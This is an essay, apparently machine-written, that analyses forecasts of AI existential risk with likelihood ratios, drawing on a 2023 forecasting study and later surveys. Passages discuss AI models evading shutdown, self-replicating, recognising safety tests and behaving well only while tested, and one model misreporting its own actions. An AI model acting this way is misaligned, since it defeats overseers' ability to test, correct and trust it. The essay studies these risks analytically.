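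Participants did give reasons for preferring one structure over another. Stella, in the concerned group, argued that someone will eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal, and that safe systems built earlier will help only if they can stop it. A system kept safe by limiting its abilities probably couldn't. Gus, a sceptic, replied to such arguments that an AI might have any number of aims, including indifference to people, and put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. That figure covers only one step in Gus's chain, and Gus thought some other sceptics would find even 15% too high.

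### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely alongside machines smarter than they are.

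An extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, so it takes evidence with a very large likelihood ratio to make it probable. Someone who starts at 0.10% needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 25% needs a ratio of only 3. For the second person to drop to 0.10%, evidence of safety would have to cut their odds by a factor of 333.

The maxim can't settle which starting point is right, because you need a prior before you can apply it. But it does explain why the debate was frustrating, since each side was waiting for the other to meet a burden of proof that the other didn't think it had. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a worried reader looking for refutations of particular arguments will mostly find sceptics repeating that the distant future is hard to predict. A sceptical reader who wants to know exactly how AI would kill people will often find theory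 instead.

### How much of the gap is about timing

The institute's main question covered the period up to 2100 and defined catastrophe very strictly. When it asked about other harms and longer periods, the two groups' answers were much closer. The table includes a cluster of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

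| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% | 5.8 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 3.8 |
| Any outcome in the cluster by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| Any outcome in the cluster within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.4 |

Most of the narrowing comes from counting more kinds of harm, which reduces the gap from 5.8 to 1.9. Extending the period to a thousand years then removes another 1.4. The amount each change removes could depend on which is made first, but we can't check this without forecasts of existential catastrophe over a thousand years.

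The concerned group thought that trouble, if it came, would probably come before 2100. Its median for the cluster was 3% for 2100 to 2200 and 1% for 2200 to 3000. The sceptics' medians rose from 7.6% before 2100 to 12% for 2100 to 2200 and 20% for 2200 to 3000. Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. One sceptic, alias James, said their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

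The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance and the concerned group an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

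The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people in those centuries, as happened with self-driving cars. They thought machines would acquire physical skills more slowly than mental ones, and that an AI needs physical skills to gain control of resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century and then not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave that outcome a 4% chance.

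The two groups agree less about the next thousand years than the figures of 30% and 40% suggest. Those figures combine human extinction with outcomes in which humanity survives but is miserable, and the groups differed on which of these outcomes were more likely. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. The two groups could therefore assign similar probabilities to "something terrible" and still want protection against different things.

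### What forecasters got right and wrong after 2022

Some of these expectations can now be checked. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

The tournament asked 172 questions, and the answers to 38 of them are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those 38. Four of those questions concern AI's performance on hard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

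| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio favouring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results clearly aren't independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores. The combined ratio is therefore probably well below the 65 or so we would get by multiplying the four ratios, though it still favours the experts.

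Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors there were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The assumption that the world changes slowly worked well in general but badly for AI, which is some reason to think that AI belongs in a different reference class from other technologies, at least for predicting test scores.

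Later forecasts had the same fault. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. That summer, leading forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

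The worried side has erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

The sceptics' case depends more on how quickly AI changes society than on test scores, and the evidence on that is mixed. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. But by some measures AI is spreading faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion a year by July.

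### Estimates in 2026

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

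The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. In the nine months between two surveys, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the two groups shrank by more than half.

Superforecasters are now more pessimistic than experts about one kind of AI danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. This is a far smaller harm than an existential catastrophe, so these superforecasters could still think extinction about as unlikely as the 2023 sceptics did.

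People who were already worried have become more so. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Even the one who expected it soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

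*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. Christiano is one of the five researchers in the concerned group's top question from 2023, which was whether at least three of them would halve their estimates of the risk. His warning is about timing and doesn't give a probability, but it doesn't sound as if he has halved his estimate.

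The figures suggest that forecasters and AI experts have converged on when advanced AI will arrive, while a smaller group now expects it within months or a few years. However, these groups are not the 22 people from the 2023 study, and the AI experts were not selected for being worried about the technology.

### Why a good record on capabilities may not carry over to risk

If the superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, the panel's own forecasts imply only a limited correction to the sceptics' view of the danger. The panel's question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

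The difference between 2% and 10% is 1.7 in log-odds, so even someone who went from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would cover less than a third of the distance between the two groups of 2023. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would start at 6%, and learning that progress was rapid would raise their log-odds by only 0.6. This is only a rough comparison because the catastrophes are defined differently. The two forecasts also don't isolate the effect of speed. Alexander illustrates the problem with an election. A party may be more likely to win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party did any damage. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways that make it dangerous.

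The 2023 sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so its arrival would hardly surprise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.10%, and thinks a catastrophe would require powerful AI, should raise that estimate to only 0.11% on learning that such AI will definitely arrive this century. Learning that it will arrive by 2030 could raise the estimate further, because there would be more time before 2100 for things to go wrong. But this person's confidence rests mostly on the belief that powerful AI won't kill everyone, and an AI winning a maths medal is little evidence about whether that belief is true.

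Participants in the 2023 study disagreed about both how likely very fast economic growth was and whether it would be bad news. The concerned group put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 at 43%, while the sceptics put it at 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Growth on that scale would suggest that AI is very powerful, but also that people have controlled it well enough to get rich from it.

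The tournament's data also give no reason to trust one side's risk estimates more because of its forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term dangers. Only 38 questions have resolved so far, many of them unrelated to AI, so the analysis could have missed a real connection. More will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

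### Should honest people end up agreeing?

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal estimates of an event's probability if both follow Bayes' rule exactly, start from the same prior, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Two people with the same prior can reach agreement by exchanging their estimates, without showing each other their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a 10% probability that an AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then privately sees one of two independent test results. Alice's result multiplies her odds by 9, raising her estimate to 50%. Bob's divides his odds by 9, lowering his estimate to about 1%. When Alice announces 50%, Bob can work out that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9, so he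 multiplies his own odds by 9. Alice uses Bob's announcement in the same way, and both arrive at 10%. In harder cases they may need to exchange several rounds of estimates.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Bob puts the chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. If they meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than 10% or 15%, but few conversations go like this.

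Aaronson found that people can reach agreement without a long exchange, though he had suspected they might need one. The number of bits two people need to exchange to come within ε of each other with high probability grows in proportion to 1/ε², no matter how much each of them knows. For a difference of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, and 400 bits is about 50 characters of text. Constant factors could make the real figure much larger, but eight weeks on a forum still leaves plenty of time. However, the result doesn't show that real people could do the necessary calculations, because Aaronson's method for carrying them out with limited computing power still takes an impractical amount of time.

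If the length of the conversation isn't what prevents agreement, the likely explanation is that the two people started with different priors. Aaronson asks where different priors could come from. If they come from different teachers or careers, then the two people had the same prior before those influences, and their supposed priors are conclusions drawn from different experiences. Tracing the differences back far enough leads to genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed. Rosenberg and colleagues also wondered whether personality played a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience.

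A person who takes this worry seriously might move their estimate towards the other side's, but it is unclear how far. The midpoint between 0.10% and 25% is about 12.6% if we average the probabilities and 1.8% if we average the log-odds.

The persistent gap in the 2023 study doesn't prove that the participants had different priors, because they didn't meet Aumann's other conditions. People make mistakes with probabilities, and these participants often didn't trust one another's judgment. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their own estimates if those researchers had halved theirs. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so Gus might have no reason to change even if they did.

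Even perfect reasoners could have a lasting disagreement while assigning the same initial probability to danger. Aumann's prior covers every possible state of the world, including what tests would show in each one. Suppose two people both start with a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, but one thinks the evaluation flags 10% of safe systems and the other thinks it flags 40%. They have different priors in Aumann's sense, even though they give danger the same initial probability and differ only in the likelihood ratio.

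## Do the two sides read the same test results differently?

To find out whether two people would read a test result differently, we need to know what each would believe after seeing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study comes close to showing this, because participants forecast how particular events would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. They did expect to read the same findings differently, but the widest differences were often between members of the same group.

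### From a forecast to a likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds of catastrophe after a finding by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio. If U is a catastrophe and C is the finding,

$$\frac{P(C\mid U)}{P(C\mid \neg U)}=\frac{P(U\mid C)\,/\,P(\neg U\mid C)}{P(U)\,/\,P(\neg U)}$$

Of the study's questions, the one that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Yael, in the concerned group, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% if the answer were yes. Yael's odds would rise from 0.297 to 0.439, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The estimate of Blake, a sceptic, would rise from 0.20% to 0.22%, a ratio of about 1.1.

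We can learn more from people who also said how likely the finding was, because

$$P(C\mid U)=\frac{P(U\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(U)}$$

Yael put the chance that METR would report these abilities at 31.5%. Yael's figures imply that METR would do so in 42% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 28% of those that don't. Blake's figures imply 16.5% and 15.0%. Because these are nearly equal, the finding would give Blake little information about whether a catastrophe is coming.

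A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael from 5.00 to 5.29 in log-odds, while a "no" would narrow it to 4.81. Both changes are small compared with the initial gap. If two people started with the same prior and read every finding as differently as Blake and Yael would read a "yes" here, it would take about 17 independent findings to produce a gap of 5.00. People who have followed AI for years may well have seen that many, so some of the gap between their 2023 forecasts could have built up this way.

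### Three answers from the same question

Blake and Yael are only two of the 22 participants. The result changes if we use figures for each whole group, which Rosenberg and colleagues report in two forms.

| Forecasts used | Sceptical | Ratio | Concerned | Ratio | Effect of a "yes" on the log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake and Yael | 0.20% to 0.22% | 1.1 | 22.9% to 30.5% | 1.5 | Widens by 6% |
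| Median update in each group | 0.10% to 0.25% | 2.5 | 22.9% to 30.5% | 1.5 | Narrows by 9% |
| Group medians before and after | 0.10% to 1% | 10 | 25% to 25% | 1 | Narrows by 40% |

The bottom row differs so much from the top one because a group's median before a finding and its median after can come from different people. Suppose, using invented figures, that three sceptics start at 0.02%, 0.1% and 1%, and a "yes" would move them to 5%, 0.11% and 1% respectively. The median rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the person who started in the middle hardly moves, and the median of the three likelihood ratios is only 1.1.

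The concerned group's medians can't describe one consistent person either. They are 25% after a "yes" and 22.8% after a "no", and someone with those two forecasts would have to start between them, not at 25%, unless they were certain of a "yes". All 11 members expected to change their forecasts, eight becoming more worried and three less, so the ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the group considered the finding irrelevant. Among the sceptics, nine would become more worried and two wouldn't change.

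The calculation for Blake and Yael describes two real people, but their likelihood ratios may not be typical of their groups. They were the median pair for the question's expected effect on disagreement, and a pair can be at the median on that measure even if each person's likelihood ratio is unusual for their group.

The individual forecasts, which the institute released with its code, could settle much of this. They would show how many of the 121 pairs would move closer together after a "yes", and whether the sceptics who started lowest would also move furthest. They can't show whether everyone had the same kind of finding in mind.

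### Disagreement inside each group

Rosenberg and colleagues give enough detail about seven participants to compare their readings of the METR question.

| Participant | Group | Chance of a "yes" | Risk before | Risk after a "yes" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 263 |
| Gus | Sceptical | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| Flint | Sceptical | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
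| Blake | Sceptical | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.1 |
| Yael | Concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 |
| Riley | Concerned | 55% | 30% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Ume | Concerned | 6% | 60% | 3% | 0.02 |

Kim feared that a single mistake, or one malicious person, could release a self-copying AI that nobody could find. Kim still thought extinction unlikely, because it is hard to kill everyone and other AI systems would help defend people. Gus would take the finding to mean that developers were building systems that are hard to control and on their way to acting independently. Riley expected it to prompt a better policy response but also to mean that advanced AI was closer, and wasn't sure which would matter more.

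Ume, from the concerned group, would become far less worried if a system demonstrated the abilities being tested. Ume argued that a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would probably be clever enough not to reveal itself, so a system that did pass was most likely well aligned and cooperating with its testers. After such a result, Ume would put the risk at 3%, and Kim, the sceptic, would put it at 5%.

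Someone with a very low forecast can therefore still react strongly to evidence. Kim's initial forecast was one in 5,000, but Kim would have given this finding more weight than anyone else in the table.

People who already expect a finding have less room to react to it. Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance, so after a "yes" Blake's estimate could consistently rise from 0.20% to at most 1.3% (0.20% divided by 15%). That caps the likelihood ratio at about 6.7. Kim gave a "yes" only a 0.1% chance, so Kim's cap was about 1,250.

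### What would count as a "yes"?

The detailed criteria require models to be able to make workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. An evaluator must show this in real-world conditions or a close simulation, but decides for itself what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts decides what most of them believe.

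Very different events could meet these conditions. James, a sceptic, pointed out that models could have barely adequate versions of these abilities without using them outside a test or harming anyone. Ash, another sceptic, could imagine models meeting them in an "underwhelming" way. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met the conditions. Blake would have given a much lower probability if the question had been about a leading model doing these things unprompted in the real world.

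Rosenberg and colleagues recognise that participants may have been picturing different events, a point they credit to Alex Lawsen. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two people agree that a marginal laboratory result would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and that a real escape from human control would have a ratio of 20. One thinks that in a safe future 95% of "yes" answers would be marginal results, while the other thinks half would be. Their ratios for "yes" are then

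$$0.95\times1.1+0.05\times20\approx2.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times1.1+0.5\times20\approx10.6$$

On paper they disagree by a factor of five about what the evidence means. Once METR published the details, they would read them identically.

The question is open until the end of 2030, and OpenAI's findings from 2026 are relevant to parts of it. The hacking ability behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating could help a model get resources or avoid shutdown. GPT-6.1 Astra's ability to misreport its own actions would make it harder for people to notice a problem in time. Neither finding is enough for a "yes" on its own, because an evaluator would have to conclude that leading models had all three abilities.

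Another question in the 2023 study is closer to the result for GPT-6.1 Astra, though it set a higher bar. The question was whether a large, leading model would show by 2030 that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. Blake and Zoe, a concerned participant, both gave this a 10% chance. If it happened, Blake's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.20% to 0.22%, while Zoe's would fall from 21% to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Zoe was unusual, as five of the seven concerned participants who answered would have become more worried.

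Zoe's comments on the METR question suggest one reason an alarming result can reassure someone. Zoe reasoned that if evaluators are good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030, the world is handling the problem better than it might have. James similarly expected a "yes" to make people work harder on alignment and safeguards.

The same reasoning could divide people over GPT-6.1 Astra. The model misbehaved, but its developer found out and did not release it. Suppose two people agree that the misbehaviour doubles the odds of catastrophe. One had little faith in company testing, so she sees the decision not to release the model as very good news and gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The other expected any company to do the same and gives it a ratio of 0.9. Multiplied by two, these give overall ratios of 0.8 and 1.8, so the same report makes the first person less worried and the second more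 worried. They disagree only about how much the episode reveals about the company.

### When a passed test is little comfort

Ume's argument makes it harder to use clean test results as evidence of safety, because a dangerous model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over.

If a test flags 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2. Three passes on independent tests multiply the odds by 0.008, so someone who started with a 25% probability of danger ends at about 0.3%.

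Now suppose that half of all dangerous models can recognise any test of this kind and always pass, while the test still catches 80% of the rest. After n passes, the likelihood ratio is

$$0.5+0.5\times0.2^{\,n}$$

Three passes give a likelihood ratio of 0.504, which lowers a 25% probability that the model is dangerous only to 14.4%. A hundred passes would lower it to 14.3%. More testing hardly helps because nearly all dangerous models that pass three times are ones the test can't catch.

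Two people can both start with a 25% estimate that a model is dangerous, watch it pass the same three tests, and still disagree about the risk afterward. If one thinks 5% of dangerous models can hide their abilities from the tests and the other thinks 50% can, their estimates fall to 1.9% and 14.4% respectively. This gap of 2.2 in log-odds comes entirely from their views of the tests. Researchers could narrow it by building models known to conceal a dangerous ability and counting how many the tests miss, though a model not built for this purpose might conceal its abilities differently.

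Passing a safety test can even raise the probability that a model is dangerous. If every dangerous model passes and a clumsy test wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a dangerous model is about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9). Ume's forecasts follow the same pattern, since they imply that METR would fail to report the three abilities in 99.7% of the futures that end in catastrophe but in only 85% of those that don't. If METR didn't report them, Ume's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 60% to about 64%, while Yael's would fall from 22.9% to 19.4%.

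Ume also doubted that evaluators would dare to run such a test in a sufficiently open environment on a system powerful enough to pass it. If they didn't, the absence of a finding would be weak evidence of what the system could do. We need to know which tests people ran, as well as which ones the model passed, before treating a clean record as evidence.

### Is very fast growth good news?

Most participants moved in the same direction on the METR question. They were much more divided over world economic growth above 15% in a year, which would make ten of them more worried about AI and eight less worried.

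Vincent and Stella, two members of the concerned group, would read such fast growth in opposite ways. Vincent would put the risk at 60% if it occurred and 13.9% if it didn't, while Stella would put the risk at 1% if it occurred and 19.8% if it didn't. Combined with the chance each gave to fast growth, these figures imply starting estimates of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella.

| | Before | After very fast growth | Likelihood ratio |
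|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 30% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Stella | 10% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.3 | 5.0 | |

After that single piece of news, two people on the same side would be nearly as far apart as the two groups' medians were at the end of the study.

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common, so fast growth would be a sign of dangerous abilities. Stella noted that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had built extremely powerful systems and kept control of them. For a catastrophe to follow, some later system would have to defeat both the control methods that had worked and the AI systems already under control.

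Part of their disagreement may therefore be about the wording. If the question had counted all production, including production by AI systems nobody controlled, Stella's main reason for optimism would have been much weaker. Vincent's argument doesn't depend on who controls the AI.

The sceptics were divided too. Ash's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, a likelihood ratio of 5, and Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%, a ratio of 0.7. Flint saw no connection, because Flint thought extinction would come from badly misaligned AI, which could arise with or without fast growth.

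Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that debates about whether AI will cause explosive growth should pay more attention to what such growth would mean for safety. The example of Vincent and Stella supports this. They gave similar probabilities of explosive growth, 35% and 52%, so comparing only those forecasts would miss most of their disagreement.

### Would a disaster make people more worried?

The institute also asked about two AI disasters in succession, the second worse than the first. The full criteria don't require any deaths, although the institute's summary describes AI killing large and increasing numbers of people. The first disaster could be one that caused $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by a second that caused $10 billion. The alternative was 10,000 deaths followed by 100,000.

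After about ten minutes' thought, six of the eight concerned participants who answered said these disasters would make them more worried, and two said less worried. When the institute asked for an hour's work on a version of the question, three said they would be more worried and four said less worried. After such disasters, one concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 90% and another would put it at 6%.

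Eight of the 11 sceptics would become more worried, two less, and one wouldn't change. Their median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, while the concerned group's would fall from 25% to 17%. As with the METR question, individual forecasts may change very differently from these medians.

An AI disaster shows that AI can do great harm and that people didn't prevent it. Someone who expected safeguards to work would be surprised mainly by the failure to prevent it. But a disaster also gives survivors a warning, which could reasonably encourage someone who already expected AI to be dangerous and most feared a catastrophe with no warning at all. James, a sceptic, saw disasters partly in this way. Discussing questions about AI doing something bad by 2030, James compared humanity to an immune system that responds to an attack, and said that bad behaviour by an AI would not be enough to raise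 the forecast.

A future disaster might not settle the argument, because both sides could agree that it was terrible and still disagree about whether a worse one had become more likely.

### Whose change of mind counts?

Most people can't assess technical evidence about AI themselves, so they rely partly on what experts think. An expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence.

The two groups trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, cutting the odds by a factor of five, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, multiplying the odds by 10. The concerned group's median would rise only from 25% to 28%, multiplying the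 odds by about 1.2.

The researchers' change of mind might even reassure some people and worry others. All eight concerned participants who answered would find it reassuring. In their main text, Rosenberg and colleagues count two sceptics who would be reassured and seven whose views wouldn't change, but a table in their appendix lists six whose views wouldn't change and one who would become more worried. So at most one of the 17 people who answered would take it as a bad sign, and most of the disagreement was over whether it mattered at all.

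Rosenberg and colleagues think participants who considered the other side's reasoning flawed could easily imagine its experts changing their minds for equally poor reasons. A ratio close to 1 is a consistent response to an expert you don't trust. But each side can then dismiss the people best placed to point out its mistakes.

Some sceptics did, however, take account of views outside their own group. One raised a forecast partly because they learned how worried some of the people who had helped develop AI were, including Geoffrey Hinton. Another was influenced by the unexpectedly high estimate of someone they had talked to. A third started at 0.1%, cut the forecast, then doubled it because most other participants were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds, and finished at 0.02%.

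James even treated the researchers' worry as a reason for optimism. James argued that the more the people working on AI safety fear a catastrophe, the harder they will work to prevent it, so their high estimates of the risk helped justify a low one. On this view, it could be bad news if the researchers relaxed. James also suspected that low estimates like James's own might give the researchers more reason to worry. If both sides reasoned this way, sharing their estimates could push them further apart.

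The five researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. By late 2026 Christiano wanted a pause in AI development, and Soares was warning audiences that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Unless Christiano or Soares changes his view by 2030, a "yes" would require Nanda, Ngo and Shah all to halve their estimates. After a "no", the concerned group's median would rise to about 32% and the sceptics' median would not change.

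### What happened when people heard the case for danger

All these likelihood ratios come from people's predictions of how they would react, and those predictions may be wrong. An event at Harvard University in March 2026 provides some evidence of how people actually respond to the same information, although the people there heard arguments rather than a new test result.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power,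 assuming nobody outside the AI companies did much to interfere.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. If these were one person's forecasts, the likelihood ratio would be 2.3 for the median and 1.3 for the average. The median again exaggerates the typical change, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Another 29 chose a higher range the second time, and six chose a lower one.

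People's responses depended on how much they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it. The last column is a rough calculation that starts each group at 50%, since familiarity was not significantly related to people's initial estimates.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change | Approximate likelihood ratio |
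|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points | 1.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points | 1.1 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points | 0.9 |

Well-informed people shifted less, as we would expect if they had already taken the arguments into account. That may also partly explain why discussion had so little effect in the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran.

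Kestin and Soares suggest another explanation, that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their views at all, which could easily be due to chance.

The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50% before it. In 2023, the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question that didn't ask them to assume the companies would be left alone. Some people may also have felt pressure to give a more worried answer after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and the study had no comparison group.

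Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which is strong evidence that the audience became more worried. Of the people who moved, 29 moved up and six moved down. That pattern is 3,734 times as likely if each of them had an 83% chance of moving up as it is if they had a 50% chance. The ratio is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because a persuasive talk could have the same effect whether or not it is.

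## Do the two sides weigh harms and lost benefits differently?

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask the participants in its 2023 study to compare the harm of a missed catastrophe with the harm of a needless restriction, though some sceptics made relevant remarks. Economists and philosophers have quantified this trade-off, and their estimates differ more than the two groups' probabilities do.

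### When would the two groups reach different verdicts?

The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. If both groups used the same cost ratio, they would reach different verdicts only if that ratio was between 4 and about 830. Rosenberg and colleagues quote several sceptics who took small risks seriously. One of them, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

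Restricting AI at a risk of 1% makes sense only if a missed catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as a needless restriction. For the deaths of more than 60% of humanity, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, so if both used a ratio just above 99, both would favour restriction. The same ratio wouldn't lead the sceptics to favour restriction to prevent existential catastrophe, which they thought much less likely. Gus put that risk at 0.5%, which would require a ratio of at least 199. A sceptic can therefore believe that a 1% risk would justify restricting AI and still oppose restriction because they think the actual risk is lower.

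These sceptics' remarks are good evidence that they cared about small risks of disaster, but not that the two groups had similar values and differed only over probabilities. People can call a risk high without committing to anything, especially in a friendly discussion with others who are worried about it. None of these sceptics said what they would give up to reduce the risk, and a "policy response" could mean anything from an audit to a ban. To learn how they weighed disaster against lost benefits, someone would have to ask how many years of delayed medical progress they would accept to cut the risk from, say, 1% to 0.5%.

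### Trading extinction risk for growth

Public arguments about AI also include few disputes about values, so the clearest valuations come from people who calculate them explicitly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth.

In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The only decision is how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

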